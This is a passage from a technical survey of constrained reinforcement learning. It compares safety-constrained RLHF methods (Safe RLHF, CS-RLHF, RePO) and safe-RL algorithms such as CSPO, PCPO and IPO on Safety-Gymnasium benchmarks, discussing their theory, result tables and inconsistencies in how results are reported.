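| Safe RLHF | average cost | −2.5 |
| CS-RLHF | average cost, if positive | 0 |
| RePO | average of the positive costs, counting others as 0 | 2.5 |

The difference is the same as between the weak and strong totals of violations, but with answers in place of training episodes. Pandit and colleagues chose the average because, they argue, a limit on every answer would make training depend on the single worst one and become brittle. RePO avoids this by averaging the violations, but as a result it discourages harmful answers without excluding them.

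CS-RLHF uses a fixed penalty, so it has no multiplier that could lag, but violations can still occur during training. In the toy problem, any λ above 5 makes the limit of 0.5 the best speed. With λ = 10 and the usual step size of 0.02, the robot still ends up alternating between speeds of about 0.44 and 0.56. Pandit and colleagues prove that the excess cost at the optimum is at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest absolute reward. If rewards can be negative as well as positive, the argument needs twice that λ. The theorem does not cover the policies that training passes through before reaching the optimum, and the experiments used a moderate λ chosen by trial.

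CS-RLHF also has a better cost model, which may account for much of its gain over Safe RLHF. The tests do not separate the effect of the cost model from that of the penalty. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to words such as "dangerous" even in a refusal, so they trained a classifier on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe. On 1,172 prompts, people judged the CS-RLHF answer less harmful in 677 cases and the Safe RLHF answer in 455. On 120 prompts designed to get around safety training, CS-RLHF gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22, but these ratings came from CS-RLHF's own cost model.

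RePO sorts each batch of answers by cost. Harmless answers contribute only their reward to the update. Harmful ones contribute

(reward − λ · cost) / (1 + λ),

so a large λ makes the update for a harmful answer almost entirely about reducing harm. This is close to CRPO's switch, applied to each answer instead of to the whole policy. The weight λ rises whenever a batch contains harmful answers and never falls, up to a cap. Peng and colleagues avoid Lagrangian duality because a limit of zero on violations leaves no policy with a positive margin, which also rules out a log barrier such as ZO-LBPG's.

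Peng and colleagues tested RePO on Alpaca-7B and on Llama 3.2-3B, using Safe RLHF's public reward and cost models for training. The same models judged the results in the first three columns below, and GPT-4 judged the last one on a largely different set of prompts:

| Model and method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe answers | Safe answers, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.5 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
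| Alpaca, RePO | +1.01 | −13.9 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.9 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama, RePO | +0.16 | −12.4 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Llama rows show the compensation clearly. Safe RLHF's average cost was far below zero, yet almost a quarter of its answers were harmful according to the cost model used to train it. The Llama comparison is also fairer, because Peng and colleagues trained both versions themselves, whereas the Alpaca version of Safe RLHF was a published model. In another test, they started from a model that had an acceptable average cost but gave unsafe answers nearly half the time. Training with the average limit did not make it safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers.

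How safe these models appear depends heavily on the judge. Safe RLHF's cost model accepted 91 per cent of Safe RLHF's answers in tests by Peng and colleagues, but only 9.4 per cent in tests by Pandit and colleagues. The prompts differed, but a gap this wide suggests that the two groups also used the scores differently. Other researchers have moved away from averages in other ways. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method called RAD that constrains the whole distribution of costs. Two of RePO's seven inventors worked at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, but their experiments used small public models, not a SenseTime product.

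## Barrier, switching and Lagrangian methods on the same benchmarks

Safe learning methods are easier to compare on simulated robots than on language models, because a program counts safety violations and every method can train on the same tasks. Published rankings still disagree, partly because researchers measure safety differently and partly because the same algorithm can get very different results in different laboratories.

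### The shared tasks

OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019 with three robots and three kinds of task. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) calls it one of the most popular public benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning. Safety Gym relied on a physics interface that lost support after 2021, so Ji, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark with more robots and tasks in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023).

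In PointGoal1, a typical navigation task, a small robot drives to a goal, which then jumps to a new random place. The robot incurs a cost whenever it enters a hazard area on the floor. In other navigation tasks, the robot has to push a box or press buttons, sometimes among fragile vases or moving obstacles. Velocity tasks are simpler. A legged robot earns reward by running forward and incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed limit.

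An episode normally lasts 1,000 steps and each unsafe step has a cost of 1, so the usual limit of 25 allows unsafe behaviour in 2.5 per cent of steps. The benchmarks add up these costs without discounting, whereas most theorems limit the discounted total. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 25 spread evenly over the episode has a discounted total of only about 2.5, so the two kinds of limit are not directly comparable.

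*OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) is a software library with dozens of safe learning algorithms, including IPO and CRPO. After 10 million training steps, PPO without a constraint had a cost of 56 on PointGoal1 and 919 on HalfCheetahVelocity. A constrained method therefore has to remove about half the cost on the first task and 97 per cent on the second. The second task is not necessarily harder, since the robot can meet the constraint by running a little below the speed limit. In the Safety-Gymnasium tests, Ji and colleagues found that constrained methods earned similar rewards on velocity tasks but differed much more on navigation tasks, where the layout is random.

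### Final cost and violations during training

A comparison can report the final policy's return, the final policy's cost, or the total violation over all the policies that training ran. The last two can rank methods in opposite orders. Suppose researchers check the costs of two invented methods, A and B, ten times during training, with a limit of 25:

| Check | Cost of A | Cost of B |
|---|---|---|
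| 1 | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | 16 | 70 |
| 3 | 20 | 60 |
| 4 | 23 | 45 |
| 5 | 24 | 35 |
| 6 | 25 | 28 |
| 7 | 25 | 24 |
| 8 | 26 | 22 |
| 9 | 26 | 21 |
| 10 | 27 | 20 |
| **Total excess over 25** | **4** | **128** |

B has the better final policy, with a cost of 20 against A's 27. But its total violation is 32 times as large as A's, so A would be the better choice for a robot that learns in a real building. The total also depends on when training stops. If both curves stayed flat after the last check, A's total would catch up with B's after another 62 checks.

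Zhang and colleagues found similar differences in their 2023 comparison, which measured the share of unsafe steps both in the final policy's episodes and over the whole of training. On a task where a quadrotor follows a circle, Recovery RL and a Lagrangian method with a separate multiplier for each state had nearly equal final shares (6.2 and 6.3 per cent), but over the whole of training Recovery RL's share was 25 per cent and the Lagrangian method's was 12. On their Safety Gym task, they compared Recovery RL with Safety Layer, a method that projects unsafe actions back to safe ones. Recovery RL had a lower final share (4.1 against 5.2 per cent) but a higher share during training (6.4 against 5.8). The confidence intervals for the final shares overlap, so this reversal is uncertain.

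PID control of the multiplier also ranks differently on the two measures. Ji and colleagues report that it kept training out of the most unsafe range of costs more often than the ordinary Lagrangian update did. But in their final results for 20 navigation tasks, PID control exceeded the limit on 11 and the ordinary update on 6.

### CSPO: a correction based on the distance to the limit

Critics of the Lagrangian method say its multiplier responds too late. Belouadah and colleagues presented constraint-sensitive policy optimization (CSPO) in 2026 to address this criticism. CSPO keeps the multiplier and its usual update but adds a correction that acts as soon as the policy breaks the limit.

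The correction is based on the shortest distance the parameters must move to bring the cost back to the limit. If the cost changed at a constant rate, this distance would be g/|∇g|, where g = J_C − d is the excess cost and ∇g is its gradient. For example, if a policy has a cost of 30 and the limit is 25, the distance is 0.5 when the cost falls by 10 per unit of parameter change, and 2.5 when it falls by 2. The same excess therefore requires a larger correction where the cost changes more slowly.

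CSPO subtracts from the usual objective the penalty

(α/2) · max(0, g)² / |∇g|²,

where α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the distance that the correction aims to cover. The algorithm calculates |∇g| once per batch of episodes and then holds it fixed. In effect, the multiplier becomes

λ + α · max(0, g) / |∇g|².

With α = 0.3, the correction in the example adds 0.015 to the multiplier where the cost is steep and 0.375 where it is flat. The correction is much like the proportional term in PID control, except that the slope of the cost determines the gain.

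Belouadah and colleagues prove that the correction does not change the solutions of the constrained problem that each update tries to solve. They use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which an optimum under constraints normally satisfies. These require that the policy is within the limit, that the reward gradient balances the multiplier times the cost gradient, and that the multiplier is zero unless the policy is exactly at the limit. The added penalty and its gradient are both zero for every policy within the limit, so the correction leaves the conditions unchanged. IPO's log barrier has a nonzero gradient inside the limit, which is why IPO has a barrier bias and CSPO does not.

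The result concerns where training can end, not violations during training. The correction is zero until the policy has broken the limit, so it cannot prevent the first violation. It can also be weak. In the toy problem with α = 0.85, it lowers the robot's peak speed only from 0.81 to 0.80. Here α is the fraction of the distance back to the limit that a step of size 1 would cover. The robot's step size is 0.02, so each update covers only 1.7 per cent of that distance, while the reward still pushes the speed up.

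A second theorem guarantees that a small step reduces the violation if the excess is greater than about δ/α, where δ is the largest slope of the reward times the largest slope of the cost. In the toy problem this threshold is 10/0.85, or about 11.8, but the robot can never exceed its limit by more than 0.5, so the guarantee never applies. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 would also multiply the threshold by 10, so CSPO does not adapt to the scale of the rewards as it does to the scale of the costs.

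The correction may have been much stronger in the experiments. The published pseudocode omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from the gradient when calculating the penalty weight. For γ = 0.99, this makes the weight 10,000 times larger before clipping and smoothing.

### CSPO against eleven baselines

Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with eleven other methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, five of them velocity tasks and four navigation tasks. Each run lasted 10 million steps, or 500 epochs, with five seeds and a limit of 25. They report interquartile means, which average the middle half of the values, over the last 100 epochs. The entries below give return and cost for CSPO and four of the baselines:

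| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO with PID control | C-TRPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3232 / 24.5 | 3134 / 24.3 | 3190 / 25.3 | 3043 / 18.0 | 3124 / 26.6 |
| Humanoid | 6497 / 18.0 | 6415 / 25.5 | 6417 / 26.4 | 5451 / 15.9 | 6270 / 30.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 2008 / 15.5 | 1841 / 24.6 | 2798 / 24.2 | 2749 / 15.3 | 1826 / 23.8 |
| Hopper | 1692 / 7.1 | 607 / 22.6 | 1579 / 21.4 | 1597 / 23.2 | 186 / 27.1 |
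| Swimmer | 91 / 4.8 | 64 / 30.5 | 67 / 24.7 | 68 / 16.5 | 45 / 25.6 |
| CarButton | 0.7 / 23.4 | 0.5 / 25.8 | −1.4 / 32.7 | 0.7 / 34.8 | 1.1 / 34.7 |
| CarGoal | 27.1 / 24.0 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 6.2 / 24.6 | 23.1 / 28.3 | 27.4 / 27.1 |
| PointButton | 10.2 / 24.4 | 9.1 / 24.1 | 1.4 / 24.0 | 6.5 / 28.9 | 7.9 / 28.6 |
| PointGoal | 23.8 / 23.7 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 6.4 / 25.1 | 19.3 / 24.8 | 23.4 / 27.5 |

CSPO stayed within the limit on every task. On every task except HalfCheetah, it also had the highest return of any of these five methods that stayed within the limit. On HalfCheetah, C-TRPO's return was 37 per cent higher at the same cost. C-TRPO, which places its barrier in the size of the policy step, exceeded the limit on three navigation tasks. IPO exceeded the limit on eight of the nine tasks, by 2 to 39 per cent.

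Some of CSPO's advantage comes from treating the limit as a strict cut-off. PPO-Lagrangian fails on Humanoid with a cost of 25.5, although its return is only 1 per cent below CSPO's. On PointGoal, APPO, a Lagrangian method with an added squared penalty, stays within the limit and achieves a return of 23.1, with a confidence interval that overlaps CSPO's.

Recovery time is more direct evidence on the charge of delay. Belouadah and colleagues measured it as the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the average cost was back within the limit. CSPO recovered faster than both the ordinary Lagrangian update and PID control on all nine tasks. On PointGoal it took 3.1 epochs on average, compared with 7.1 for the Lagrangian update and 6.5 for PID control. On Hopper it took 2.3, compared with 20.7 and 9.5. APPO was faster than CSPO on Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah. CSPO generally kept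 its reward while it recovered, and it recovered more slowly where the cost was steep, as it was designed to.

But quick recoveries do not always mean fewer violations. On Ant, CSPO was over the limit about 123 times and PPO-Lagrangian 122 times. These counts appear to be epochs over the limit, since on some tasks multiplying them by the average recovery time would give more epochs than the whole run had. If so, CSPO spent about as much time over the limit on Ant as PPO-Lagrangian, in more than twice as many separate violations. CSPO's count was higher on PointButton (104 against 83) and lower on the other seven tasks.

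The recovery table does not include C-TRPO, CPO or IPO, so it cannot show whether a barrier would have avoided these violations altogether. It also ignores the size of each violation, so an epoch at a cost of 26 counts the same as one at 100. The study shows that a Lagrangian method can respond much faster than usual, but CSPO's policies still broke the limit repeatedly on most tasks.

### Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization

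CSPO responds after a violation, while Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO), which Yang and colleagues built on the smoothed log barrier, is meant to act before one. Projection-based constrained policy optimization, an older method also abbreviated PCPO, takes a reward step and then projects the policy back onto the feasible set.

PCPO's exploration bonus has two parts. A gate switches the bonus on near the limit, using the function

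σ(α₁d − α₂|g|),

where σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model and the two constants set the gate's width and sharpness. With d = 25, α₁ = 0.2 and α₂ = 1, the gate is 0.99 at the limit, 0.5 at a distance of 5 and less than 0.01 at a distance of 10. The second part favours actions with a large effect on expected cost. The aim is to make the agent learn more about the actions that matter most for the constraint.

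PCPO's bonus formula uses only absolute values, so an action that sharply raises the cost earns the same bonus as one that lowers it equally sharply. The gate is also just as open slightly outside the limit as slightly inside. The bonus can therefore reward unsafe deviations, although Yang and colleagues write that it does not. It also weakens the guarantee on reward, because PCPO's bound adds the largest possible bonus to IPO's loss of μ per constraint, and a smaller μ does not reduce this addition.

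They also claim that PCPO's cumulative violation is always lower than that of a Lagrangian method, and that the gap grows without limit during training. This cannot be true in general, because with μ = 0.5 and no bonus, the toy robot settles at 0.8. Its total violation then grows by 0.3 with every update, while the Lagrangian method's total stops growing.

The experiments are more favourable. On their four running tasks, Yang and colleagues set each limit at half the cost of an unconstrained TRPO agent. Return and cost were:

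| Task and limit | TRPO-Lagrangian | APPO | EPO | PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 250 | 1307 / 259 | 1150 / 249 | 1119 / 218 | 1342 / 239 |
| Walker, 333 | 2785 / 295 | 2798 / 336 | 2672 / 318 | 3572 / 313 |
| Ant, 465 | 3444 / 467 | 3469 / 460 | 2975 / 442 | 3752 / 449 |
| HalfCheetah, 450 | 3303 / 515 | 3373 / 449 | 2680 / 429 | 3747 / 432 |

PCPO had the highest return of these four methods on every task. It was also much more consistent than TRPO-Lagrangian, with a 95 per cent interval for cost of ±16 on HalfCheetah, compared with ±294. EPO, which penalises cost only beyond the limit, also met all four limits, but its return was 17 to 28 per cent lower than PCPO's. Penalising cost before it reaches the limit was therefore not necessary for the final policy to meet the limit, but it may have helped PCPO get a higher return.

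These limits are 10 to 19 times the usual 25. They allow a robot to exceed its speed limit in a quarter to almost half of the steps, so the results may not apply to the standard tasks.

### When the same baseline gives different results

Belouadah and colleagues ran their baselines in OmniSafe, so their results for PPO-Lagrangian should resemble those that the library's own developers published. Milosevic and colleagues tested the same baseline in their C3PO study, also with 10 million steps and a limit of 25. The three sets of results, again return and cost, are:

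| Velocity task | OmniSafe developers | C3PO study | CSPO study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3262 / 12.1 | 3210 / 28.9 | 3134 / 24.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 2946 / 3.4 | 3033 / 23.2 | 1841 / 24.6 |
| Hopper | 962 / 14.0 | 240 / 38.8 | 607 / 22.6 |

In the CSPO study, PPO-Lagrangian has a lower return on HalfCheetah than CSPO, which reaches 2008. But the return that Ji and colleagues report for PPO-Lagrangian on this task is 47 per cent higher than CSPO's. Reported returns for other baselines vary less between papers. On the four velocity tasks that appear in both the CSPO study and the first C-TRPO paper, C-TRPO's returns in the CSPO study are within about 5 per cent of the original ones.

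The choice of implementation can matter even more. Ji and colleagues compared code for the same algorithms and found that CPO earned 78, 81 or 28 per cent of PPO's return on PointGoal1, depending on which of three libraries they used. Its cost ranged from 1.1 to 2.05 times the limit. On CarButton1, the cost of FOCOPS, a simpler relative of CPO, was 1.2 times the limit with their code and 6 times the limit with the original code, which also earned far more reward. These averages come from three or more seeds, so chance may explain part of the spread.

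IPO's results vary in the same way. Dey and colleagues reported a cost of 143 for it on CarButton1, while Belouadah and colleagues reported 34.7 on the task they call CarButton. Both costs are over the limit, but IPO appears to hardly constrain the agent in the first result and to constrain it somewhat too little in the second.

Tuning was also unequal. Belouadah and colleagues used α = 0.85 for CSPO on the velocity tasks and 0.3 on the navigation tasks, but list a single setting for each baseline. PPO-Lagrangian had the same initial multiplier and multiplier learning rate on all nine tasks, although their tests showed it to be more sensitive to both than CSPO. They also tried a rule that sets α from the size of the violation. It controlled the cost about as well as the fixed values but did not consistently improve the reward.

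Independent comparisons would help, but they leave out the methods that matter most here. The final Safety-Gymnasium results cover Lagrangian methods, CPO and several projection methods, but not IPO or CRPO. Jiaming Ji, the first author of both benchmark papers, is also an author of CUP, one of the methods compared. Dey, Yang and Belouadah and their colleagues all tested IPO against their own algorithms. The researchers who developed PCRPO and RRPO likewise ran the comparisons of those methods with CRPO.

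Recovery RL's results show how much this can matter. It clearly outperformed the other methods in its inventors' own tests, but Zhang and colleagues found it comparatively ineffective at reducing cost, and an ordinary Lagrangian method had a lower share of unsafe steps during training on five of their six tasks. They attribute Recovery RL's poor results to errors in its risk critic. However, they wanted to avoid adjustments for individual tasks, and they do not describe training the critic on recorded violations beforehand, a step that the inventors had found important.
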